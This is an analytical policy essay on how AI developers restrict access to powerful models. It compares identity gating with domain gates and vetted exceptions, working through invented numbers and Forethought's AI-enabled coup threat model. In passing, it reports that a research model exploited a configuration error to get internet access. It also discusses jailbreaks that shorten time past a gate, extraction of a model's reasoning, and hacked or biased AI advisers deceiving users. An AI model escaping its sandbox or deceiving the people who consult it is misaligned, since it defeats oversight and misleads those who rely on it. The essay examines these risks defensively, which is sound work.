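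OpenAI had its safeguards ready when it announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check cyber and biology answers while the model writes them. In higher-risk cases, the service can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks. It judged that Sol was below its "Critical" level for cyber risk.

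At the government's request, OpenAI still began with a small group of partners. About 20 customers had approval, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government approved them one at a time, The Next Web (2026) reported. OpenAI accepted this process as a short-term step but said it shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

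OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release. Its tests couldn't cover every way that people might combine the model with other tools, and it wanted to learn whether the safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. A preview can show whether they do for the kinds of customer who take part. But a preview with twenty organisations using the API and Codex reveals much less about how the safeguards would affect a student asking biology questions in ChatGPT, where the model wasn't available at first.

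The restriction also covered two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so people waiting for it mainly missed a lower price rather than better advice, while those waiting for Sol went without a stronger model. The wait was short. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the date for public access, and *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) confirmed the next day that all three models were generally available.

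The 13-day delay probably mattered little for most people, but from 26 June to 1 July it overlapped with the suspension of Fable 5. During those five days, selected organisations could use GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5, while the public could use neither Sol nor Fable 5. OpenAI didn't name its approved customers when the preview began, so a city about to sign a contract couldn't have found out whether the other party was one of them.

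In this case, identity gating added little obvious protection beyond the domain gate. OpenAI released the model roughly on the schedule it had announced, and the published accounts don't show whether the preview changed the safeguards, so they are weak evidence that reserving the model prevented any harm. There is still a good reason for a short delay, because a small preview can reveal a serious fault before millions of people encounter it.

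### Gemini 4 Argon and general skills in security teams' hands

Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It first gave access to selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme and hadn't set a date for public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Some testers and government users also had access. dpa-AFX's *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026) reports that Google had delayed a broader release over concerns about misuse.

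Google checks the background of each organisation that applies to Fairwind. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and can't share or resell it. Google lists more than 650 partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, a post about an earlier, specialised cyber model, but doesn't say how many of them got Argon.

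These conditions suit a cyber model better than a general one. Google advertised Argon for long legal and financial tasks, including analysing documents and charts. That is close to what the city official needs, but the programme gave the model to people who respond to security breaches. Under the rules, even a partner's own contract lawyers couldn't use Argon.

Thousands of Google employees used Argon internally, and Google says the model increased submissions of code written with AI agents by more than 35 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. That claim is about programming, so it doesn't show that Google gained better strategic advice. But a developer that reserves a model for other organisations' security teams can still use the whole model in its own business, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

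About two weeks after the announcement, Google opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers. The cheaper subscription cost $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The official's city could easily afford that, though some students couldn't. Free users of the Gemini app still had to use an older model, because of the price rather than an identity check.

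It is easier to plan around a wait if the developer says when it will end. OpenAI promised a broader release of GPT-5.6 within weeks and kept that promise. Google gave no date for Argon, and Anthropic gave none for Fable 5 when it expanded Glasswing a week before the model's launch. An official who had known a better model was seven days away might have postponed signing a ten-year contract. A developer can't always predict when its safeguards will be ready, but it could publish the tests they must pass and report progress while the model remains restricted.

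## Does open strategic help keep advisory power from concentrating?

Supporters of domain gating expect it to spread advisory power, because everyone can ask the same model for general advice. In 2026 the public usually waited only weeks for a model that selected organisations already had. The argument for open access mainly concerns much stronger models, because even a short period of exclusive use of those could matter.

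### How exclusive access could help someone take power

Davidson and two co-authors, Finnveden and Hadshar, make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. It has four premises:

1. AI will become better than the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.
2. A company will be able to run enormous numbers of these AI experts at once.
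3. Only a few people will have access to the strongest systems.
4. Nobody else will be able to stop those people, because nobody else will have systems as good.

The number of AI copies a company could run depends on how efficiently they use computing power. If AI systems were as efficient as the human brain, a company might be able to run up to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, about five times as long as a person, so the company would have the labour of about 50 billion people. If the systems were a thousand times less efficient, it would still have the labour of 50 million people, far more than any government ministry employs.

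Forethought expects access to narrow both between companies and within them. Fewer companies may be able to afford the largest training runs, and one whose AI does its own research could gain a growing lead over the others. A government might also merge several projects for security reasons. Within a company, automation could reduce the number of human researchers who need the strongest models. Chief executives and heads of state could still demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, and their staff would find it hard to refuse.

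A leader with sole access to strategic help from AI could use it to search the constitution for weaknesses, choose allies and plan how to remove checks on power, with a plausible excuse for each step. Opponents with equally good systems could expose the plan, so Forethought sees unequal access as the main danger of AI strategic help.

The premises about skill and access are the least certain. Forethought accepts that nobody knows how far AI will surpass people at campaigning and political strategy. The persuasion experiments don't settle the question, since most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. As of late 2026, no company had a clear lead over the rest, and open-weight models were only months behind. But even while several companies compete, access can narrow to fewer people inside one of them, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than one company taking the lead.

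### Who should have each skill

Giving everyone a dangerous skill would prevent exclusive access, but it would create a risk that terrorists or hostile states get the skill too. Forethought compares this proliferation risk with the risk of a coup, depending on who has the skill.

| Who can use a dangerous skill | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person or small group | Very high | Low while they keep it secure |
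| Several trusted, independent groups | Much lower, because they can check one another | Limited if they all keep it secure |
| Everyone | Low | High for skills such as weapons design |
| Nobody | Low if nobody can get round the safeguards | Low on the same condition |

Withholding a skill from everyone is less safe than it looks if one insider can get round the safeguards, because that insider becomes the only person who can use it. A domain gate without exceptions has this problem because the developer can switch off its own classifiers, so a few of its staff may be the only people who can use the hazardous skills.

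Vetted exceptions help penetration testers do their jobs and also reduce coup risk, because defenders outside the company would have comparable skills if an insider misused the model to attack a government network. Filtering a skill out of the training data comes closer to withholding it from everyone, although someone with the weights could try to train it back in.

Who should have access depends on the capability. Forethought would usually give the public access to strategic help, because it is mostly beneficial and unlikely to cause a catastrophe when everyone has it. Cyber capabilities should go first to people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military, and then to more defenders. Several parties should monitor this work, in case someone secretly exploits flaws instead of patching them.

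Employees and auditors should have strong AI research skills, so that an executive can't give a model a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect. Military skills should remain restricted, and several government bodies should oversee how people develop and use them.

Domain gating closely follows the rule for strategy, and vetted exceptions partly follow the rule for cyber skills. But a gate on a public model doesn't determine who inside a company may use AI for research, or who oversees a government's military systems.

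### What open access makes more equal

Open access removes much of the advantage that a waste contractor on a vetted list would have over the city official. It also lets a small opposition party analyse a government bill without hiring a large policy staff. But people with the same model may still get unequal advice, because some can afford to run it longer or run more copies. Forethought therefore also treats concentrated computing power as a form of exclusive access. In a single contract negotiation, the thousandth copy probably adds much less than the first, so the official may get most of the benefit from an ordinary subscription. But a national campaign could use a thousand copies to study a thousand districts, and a poorer rival would fall much further behind.

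Access may also become less open. In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives three reasons to expect this. Developers want to prevent misuse and distillation. Serving another user takes scarce computing power, whereas selling another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. The US government may start using access to American models as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

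Leicht expects a new model to reach US security agencies first, then trusted defenders, then companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it months later, often through products that limit how they can use it. He argues that falling prices wouldn't solve this, because last year's capabilities get cheaper while the best current ones get more expensive. A competitor who needs the best advice would still have to pay for the newest model.

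Later events in 2026 supported part of this forecast. The US government delayed or suspended new models, but the public got them within weeks, not after the next generation had arrived. Leicht's argument about cost is harder to dismiss, because domain gating doesn't make a model affordable or guarantee that the company has enough computing power to serve the official.

### Models that companies have not released

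On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. A university could probably have afforded that much computing for a problem it cared about, but it couldn't buy access to the model.

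Some of the results in this impressive collection may be wrong. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Other results depended on human readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one paper unintelligible.

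The manuscripts don't show how far the private model was ahead of the public one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI didn't name the model and, according to Scientific American, didn't publish its prompts. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the evaluation with a public model. The gap may have been modest, since OpenAI also credited a model it was then releasing, GPT-6 Astra, with progress on decades-old problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported this in September.

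Skill at mathematics also doesn't prove that a model gives better political advice. The manuscripts are better evidence that a company can use a strong model privately and decide when to tell anyone. OpenAI had announced in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, without saying which ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a disproof the company shared in May also came from evaluating an unreleased model. Axios reports that Anthropic and Google have also made mathematical advances, at least one of them involving an unreleased research model.

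Such delays would matter more if AI greatly accelerated its own development. At today's pace, a company that keeps a model private for three months has roughly a three-month lead. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would give it a lead equal to two and a half years at today's pace. The company could then follow domain gating perfectly with every model it released and still have far better strategic advice than the public.

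### Withheld skills and versions without safeguards

Domain gating deliberately leaves people unequal in the withheld fields. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but they now need model access too. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview by the time the article appeared in June.

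"Kingmakers" is a fair description if approved firms can find flaws and build products that their rivals can't match. Axios presents this as a possibility to watch for. The power is narrower than control over general advice, since a firm without approval can still use a public model to plan its business or negotiate with suppliers. But a group planning to seize power would have reason to pressure or infiltrate the company that decides who gets the best cyber defences.

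Access to strategic help is also somewhat unequal. AI companies train "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards, and let some employees use them. A member of the public who asks for a plan to intimidate judges should get a refusal, but an executive with a helpful-only model might get the plan. A rule against harmful objectives therefore stops most people from misusing strategic help but restricts some company insiders less.

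### Who decides what the advice says

Open access can also increase the provider's influence, because more people rely on its advice. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers use the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. Equal access makes the deception more effective, because every officer who consults the system gets the same false answer.

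The provider could have a similar effect on an election without telling an obvious lie. As an invented example, suppose 20 million voters consult one model, and a slight bias in which facts it mentions changes one vote in 200. That would change 100,000 votes, which could decide a close election, and an individual user would have little chance of noticing the bias.

Forethought wants developers to publish the model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, and to ban hidden attempts to influence users. Publishing the spec would let a journalist compare the stated rules with the model's answers. It wouldn't reveal a bias secretly trained into the model, so auditors would also need access to the training data and the model's internal workings.

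A provider can also learn what its users are planning. According to Information Age, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI denied the allegation. Even if the denial is true, a political party might hesitate to discuss its plans with a model whose provider it wants to regulate.

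The provider also decides which subjects are too dangerous to discuss, and this can affect public decisions as well as private research.

### A legislator judges a biosecurity bill

Suppose a legislator with no scientific training has to vote on a bill that would make DNA suppliers screen their orders and ban some experiments that make viruses spread more easily. Supporters tell her the bill would prevent a pandemic, and opponents tell her it would stop vaccine research. She needs epistemic help to find out which claims are true.

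| Her question | Why it matters to her vote | Likely result under a broad biology gate |
|---|---|---|
| What do similar laws cost in other countries? | The bill may put small suppliers out of business | A full answer |
| What could the proposed checks on DNA orders miss? | The bill may not work | A block, because evading such checks is a hazardous subject |
| Have the banned experiments helped anyone make vaccines? | The ban may have a medical cost | A block or an answer from a weaker model |
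| Why do virologists disagree about laboratory accidents? | She has to judge conflicting expert evidence | Possibly a block, depending on the wording |

Claude Fable 5 launched with a gate about this broad. The legislator's blocked questions would have gone to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which might have been good enough for the history of vaccine research. But a weaker model is more likely to miss an error in an expert's argument, and she can't check the argument herself.

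If a company that opposes the bill employs virologists with vetted exceptions, its lobbyist can bring a detailed AI analysis to the hearing. The government agency that drafted the bill may have its own. The legislator can ask an independent virologist to review both analyses, but she can't use an equally capable model to check every claim before the vote.

She rarely needs the hazardous details themselves. For the vote, she only needs to know that a supplier might miss a suspicious pattern if it looks at each order separately. A gate based on the level of detail could let the model explain this weakness but refuse to give instructions for exploiting it. It would be harder to build than a gate covering the whole subject, and a series of general questions could still lead to a dangerous answer.

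Where the details do matter, the legislature could have vetted scientific staff with an exception to the access restrictions. They would check the disputed claims and give members of every party a written answer that left out dangerous instructions. If only the majority party could ask them questions, the exception would increase that party's advantage over the opposition.

If the bill also regulates AI companies, the model explaining it to the legislator would come from a business with money at stake. She could ask a model from another company, but that company might have the same interest. An open-weight model run on the legislature's own computers would keep her questions private, although its developer could still have trained a bias into it.

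### Whether people would follow good advice

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that widely shared advisers could help people recognise the same danger and act on it together, as well as keep rivals equal. This might happen if people had trustworthy advisers that used sound methods to find the truth, and could rely on one another's reasoning. His main example of such a danger is uncontrolled acceleration of AI development. He insists that nobody should build the advisers to favour a particular policy, because people would then have no reason to trust them.

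Open strategic help could help an officer who stays quiet during a coup because he can't tell what his colleagues will do. If he knows that they all have reliable advisers and that each adviser will recommend resistance, he has more reason to resist. But a person who controlled the advisers could use that shared trust to convince everyone that resistance was hopeless.

Goldhaber recognises that companies could bias their advisers, that a model might flatter its user, and that developers might falsely claim to have built truthful systems. He also worries that a trustworthy adviser could take longer to build than a more capable one. These doubts are serious because a company can sell a persuasive adviser long before anyone has shown that it is wise.

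Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks people could come to trust AI judgement if good tests showed which models were reliable. Once a model had a strong record and anyone could check what it recommended, an official who ignored it would find it harder to claim an honest mistake. Agreement between models made by political opponents would be even more convincing. In Shulman's example, AI advisers could have helped officials respond to COVID-19 by recommending early containment and much more spending on vaccines.

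Testing a model's judgement in constitutional crises is much harder than testing its weather forecasts, because crises are rare and differ from one another. A model may be excellent at predicting elections but poor at deciding what a country should do about them. Shulman's conditions are a sensible standard, and a company's own claim that its model is wise wouldn't meet them. His COVID-19 example also depends on officials being able to discuss dangerous viruses with the adviser.

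Open access to strategic advice is worth having, but it may help a disciplined group more than a divided public. Even reliable advice might have little effect, since decision-makers already ignore good forecasts that are inconvenient, and many people prefer a confident commentator to a careful one. Unequal access to advice is less dangerous if powerful people ignore it too. But a small group trying to take power would have a strong reason to follow a good plan, and for the public to stop them, many people would have to notice the danger, believe the advice and act on it in time.

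### What else would have to change

Domain gating would need several other measures to stop advisory power from concentrating, starting with multiple independent providers. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from more than one project, so that one set of hidden loyalties or security flaws can't compromise all of it. The same reasoning applies to advice. If two models each give a misleading answer to one question in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will mislead on about one question in a hundred. If half of each model's mistakes come from a source they share, both will mislead on at least one in twenty. A second provider therefore helps much less if it trained its model on the first one's answers.

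Companies would also have to disclose what their internal models can do and how they use them. Forethought asks for information about capabilities, users and computing power, with secret details going only to trusted outsiders. OpenAI supports a narrower requirement that AI companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. That would reveal one cause of a growing gap, but not necessarily whether executives had a better political adviser than everyone else.

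If a developer can't safely release a strong strategic model, opposition parties, legislators from the governing party, auditors and the company's own board should have gated access to it. Forethought says these trusted users should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. An auditor with a weaker version might not find what an executive had hidden using the stronger one. If sharing the model even with them is too dangerous, several independent groups should at least be able to read the records of how others use it.

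These arrangements would protect people less in a country whose government could choose its own opposition or arrest the auditors. Giving foreign governments and journalists access could help, but it would also increase the chance of a leak. For weapons skills, that risk may justify sharing only the records of use. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a model good at finding loopholes in a budget.

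Model versions without safeguards need controls that also bind senior executives. A company could require two or more people to approve each use and keep records that no executive can delete. It could also avoid training helpful-only models, although its safety researchers would lose a useful tool for testing dangerous capabilities. Forethought suggests that an independent team should test the controls by trying to get unauthorised access.

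Governments need limits too. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports training government AI to follow the law, or at least to refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. Such a model could refuse a clearly illegal order to close a newspaper. It would help less if a president removed checks on his power by legal means, or if courts and ministers disagreed about what the law required.

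Public oversight could weaken even if companies followed all these rules. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security concerns to give the US executive and its intelligence agencies more control over AI. Once they classify information about a model, other people can't easily challenge their decisions. He recommends stronger roles for Congress, civilian agencies and outside evaluators, and protection for whistleblowers. His warning matters for schemes that share a model with "the government", because a president's staff and an opposition legislator would use it for very different purposes.

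Disclosure of internal models should come first, because auditors and opposition parties can't ask for access to a system they don't know exists.

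## Comparing the schemes on one worked case

Suppose a developer has a new model and 10 million users. All the numbers here are invented. Of these users, 200 seek serious hazardous help, such as a working exploit for a hospital's systems, and a domain gate would stop 95 per cent of them. The developer could also vet 5,000 users, of whom 0.1 per cent, or five people, would misuse their access or lose their credentials to a criminal. Assume that older public models give no serious hazardous help.

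| Scheme | People who get hazardous help | The same with 2,000 seekers | People who get the model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 200 | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Identity gating | 5 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Domain gate without exceptions | 10 | 100 | 10 million |
| Domain gate with vetted exceptions | 15 | 105 | 10 million |

The gate misses 10 of the 200 seekers (5 per cent), and the exceptions add the five bad or stolen accounts. Identity gating gives hazardous help to the fewest people, but it denies the model's advice to 9,995,000 others, including the city official with the waste contract. Compared with identity gating, a domain gate with exceptions would give the model's advice to about a million more people for each extra person who got hazardous help.

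Identity gating looks safe here mainly because the list of vetted users is short. With 15,000 users on the list and the same misuse rate, it would also give hazardous help to 15 people, and it would still serve only those on the list.

### Where the schemes break even

A domain gate without exceptions does as well as identity gating when

seekers × (1 − g) = vetted users × m

where g is the share of seekers the gate stops and m is the share of vetted users who misuse or lose their access. With the numbers above,

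g = 1 − (5,000 × 0.001) ÷ 200 = 97.5%

With exceptions, the same five vetted cases appear on both sides:

200 × (1 − g) + 5 = 5, so g = 100%

If both schemes vet the same 5,000 people, a domain gate with exceptions always does worse on this count than identity gating, because no real gate stops everyone. But the domain gate can vet fewer people. Identity gating has to vet everyone who needs the model for any purpose, whereas only people such as penetration testers and virologists need exceptions. If 1,000 of the 5,000 do such work, the exceptions add one case instead of five, and the break-even point falls to 98 per cent.

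With 2,000 seekers, a gate without exceptions has to stop 99.75 per cent of them to match identity gating. The figure for identity gating stays at five in this calculation because it depends on the length of the list. In practice it would probably rise, since more seekers would mean more false applications and more attempts to steal accounts.

Showing that a gate is this good takes a lot of testing. If 119 independent attackers all failed, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the gate stops at least 97.5 per cent of similar attackers. To claim 99.75 per cent with the same confidence, it would need about 1,200 attackers to try and all of them to fail.

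The percentage can also change suddenly, because it depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate it. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how long it takes. The developer adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans, then estimates how many attackers would persist for that long and how likely they would be to succeed.

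For example, if getting past the gate takes 100 hours and 10 of 200 seekers would spend that long, the gate stops 95 per cent of them. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that cuts the time to 10 hours, and half of the seekers would spend that long, 100 get through. The method covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer would need a separate estimate for criminal gangs and states.

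### How severity and unequal advice could reverse the ranking

The count assumes that everyone who gets hazardous help is equally dangerous. But someone who evades a gate may get only part of what they want, as AISI's testers did with Claude Fable 5. A criminal with a stolen offensive-tier account can use nearly all of the model's attack capabilities. If people who evade the gate do half as much harm on average as those who misuse vetted access, the 10 count as five, and a gate without exceptions equals identity gating at 95 per cent.

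Severity also determines whether general access is worth the extra risk. Compared with identity gating, a domain gate with exceptions gives hazardous help to 10 more people and gives the model's advice to 9,995,000 more. The table shows how much that advice would have to be worth to each of those 9,995,000 people to make up for the harm.

| Expected harm per person who gets hazardous help | Harm from 10 more people | Break-even value of the advice per user |
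|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | About $1 |
| $10 million | $100 million | About $10 |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | About $10,000 |

The middle row might describe serious cyberattacks. If 100 cities each lost $1 million by signing a bad contract, their total loss would equal the damage from the 10 attackers, so a domain gate could easily be the better choice. The last row describes a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. Ordinary advice is very unlikely to be worth $10,000 a year to the average user, so the ranking reverses. A developer in that position would need a far better gate, a model that lacks the skill, or a short list of users.

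Giving advice only to vetted users could also do harm, which would push the ranking back the other way. Suppose that each year this advice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a group of those users take over a country, causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, the same as for 10 serious cyberattackers. Nobody can estimate such a chance this precisely, and it would be much higher for a model with superhuman political skill than for today's models.

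### Substitutes, theft and defenders' gains

Every scheme matters less when substitutes are available. If an open-weight model would give the same help to four in five of these people, the number who gain anything from the hosted model falls from 15 to three under a domain gate with exceptions, and from five to one under identity gating. The schemes still rank in the same order, but the developer would now deny advice to almost 10 million people to stop two. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open weights, reaches a similar result for delays. If the only benefit of withholding a model is a head start for defenders, and every delay does some harm, the best delay shrinks to zero as adversaries find substitutes faster.

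Theft makes all three gated schemes worse because a developer can't patch or retire independent copies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out. A 5 per cent yearly chance that thieves publish a working copy would add nearly 10 expected cases to each scheme, unless the developer had removed the hazardous skill before the theft. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of an insider using an unrestricted model to hand its weights to a foreign government. None of the four schemes would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because they control customers' access and the attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

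Distillation is a bigger problem for domain gating, because many more people can collect the model's answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a second model trained on harmless coding answers may also learn skills that work in attacks. A model's private reasoning is especially useful for such training. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the success rate for extracting this reasoning fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, people can still copy the answers that every user sees.

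The benefits to defenders could change how the two domain gates rank. Exceptions raise the number of people with hazardous help from 10 to 15, but they also let honest testers and their colleagues find flaws. If that work prevented one in three of the attacks, the 15 would do only as much harm as 10. This is plausible for software that its owners patch quickly, but much less likely for pathogens.

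*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts a fuller calculation for cyber risk, multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each would do. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the level under public access. If public access corresponds to the invented case without a gate, the limit is three of the 200 seekers, and identity gating and both domain gates would fail to meet it.

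That result depends on guesses, since the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative. They took the $1 billion limit from a California law about single incidents, but their annual total consists mostly of small attacks such as phishing. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defenders' AI offset three quarters of the harm from phishing and other common attacks, the estimate would fall to $30.7 billion. The limit would then be about six seekers, which identity gating would meet and the domain gates would not. The calculation covers only harm, so it leaves out what the other 9,995,000 people would lose.

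### Evidence to demand before release

Anyone judging a real scheme should ask the developer for the following before release:

1. How many people of each kind are likely to seek hazardous help, and what could they use instead?
2. How many independent testers attacked the gate, how long did they need to get past it, and how much computing did they have?
3. How often does vetting accept a false applicant, and how often do criminals take over approved accounts?
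4. Which honest users lose help, broken down by occupation?
5. How well does the developer protect the weights, and can people use public answers to train a copy without a gate?
6. If the developer reserves the whole model, which general abilities make that necessary, and what evidence would end the restriction?

The first question is similar to what *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends including in a release memorandum: each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the restriction, and the evidence for each estimate. Anterola and colleagues would have auditors check vetting errors, stolen accounts, the security of the weights, and whether people can get access through someone else's purchase.

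The second question should specify the computing budget because a model that fails at an attack with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. Small samples also leave the success rate uncertain. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of 3 to 56 per cent. The fourth question needs a breakdown by user group because an average can hide the fact that a gate blocks nearly every biologist.

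### When to tighten or open the gate

After release, the developer's response should be as narrow as the failure.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Testers or a published jailbreak get past the gate much faster than before | Send more requests in that field to a weaker model until the gate is better |
| Related requests from several accounts add up to an attack | Close the accounts and add the pattern to the monitoring |
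| Approved users attack systems without permission, or criminals sell their credentials | Suspend the exceptions concerned and strengthen the checks |
| The gate repeatedly blocks honest work in one profession | Narrow the rule or offer an exception |
| An open-weight model matches a withheld cyber skill | Open that part of the gate after a short delay |
| The model causes serious harm through general abilities, for example by attacking systems on its own | Withdraw or reserve the whole model |

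The developer can look for related requests without reading customers' conversations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system that analyses activity across requests and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of misuse. Customers can investigate the alert in their own records and appeal against a decision. Like Anthropic's similar system, it works less well if the customer is the attacker.

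A developer also needs time to repair a gate, so it has to act before the risk becomes unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues suggest forecasting the risk over the time a repair would take, using one month as an arbitrary example. If the forecast risk reaches the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

Suppose the developer in the invented case will accept at most 20 people getting hazardous help. A gate with 5,000 exceptions must then stop at least 92.5 per cent of the 200 seekers. If testing suggests that the gate will stop only 90 per cent within a month, the developer should tighten it now. The developer could also suspend the exceptions, which would keep the total at 20 but take tools away from honest defenders.

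### What developers publish

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to the public. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead directly to harm. During training it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the model. As more people get access, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls around the model.

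Much of the account concerns models that escape or misbehave, understandably after the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Both measures address the last row of the table above well, and the pause shows that OpenAI will act on a warning sign even when doing so disrupts its work.

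For public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines alerts from employees' use of the model. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. This is the right kind of evidence, but to judge the gate, outsiders would also need to know how many of those testers got past the protections and how long it took them.

OpenAI's release condition is also hard to check from outside. The *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Two careful people could disagree about whether 15 cases, or 105, would meet that standard. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

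Other companies set different conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, lists typical provisions, including when to run evaluations, when to halt development and who oversees compliance. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count that nine of 12 policies had conditions for halting deployment. They also note that Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber risk when the company finished Mythos Preview, although the model completed the 32-step attack in six of 10 attempts. Anthropic restricted access to the model even though its policy did not require it to.

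Outside evaluators may eventually provide some of the missing evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to resources such as training data, source code and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

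The first assessments cover training and internal use, so they won't measure how many attackers get past the public gate. But their terms would suit a test of that gate. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. An evaluator with the same rights could publish how long its testers needed to get past the gate, how often vetting accepted false applicants, and how many honest users the gate turned away.
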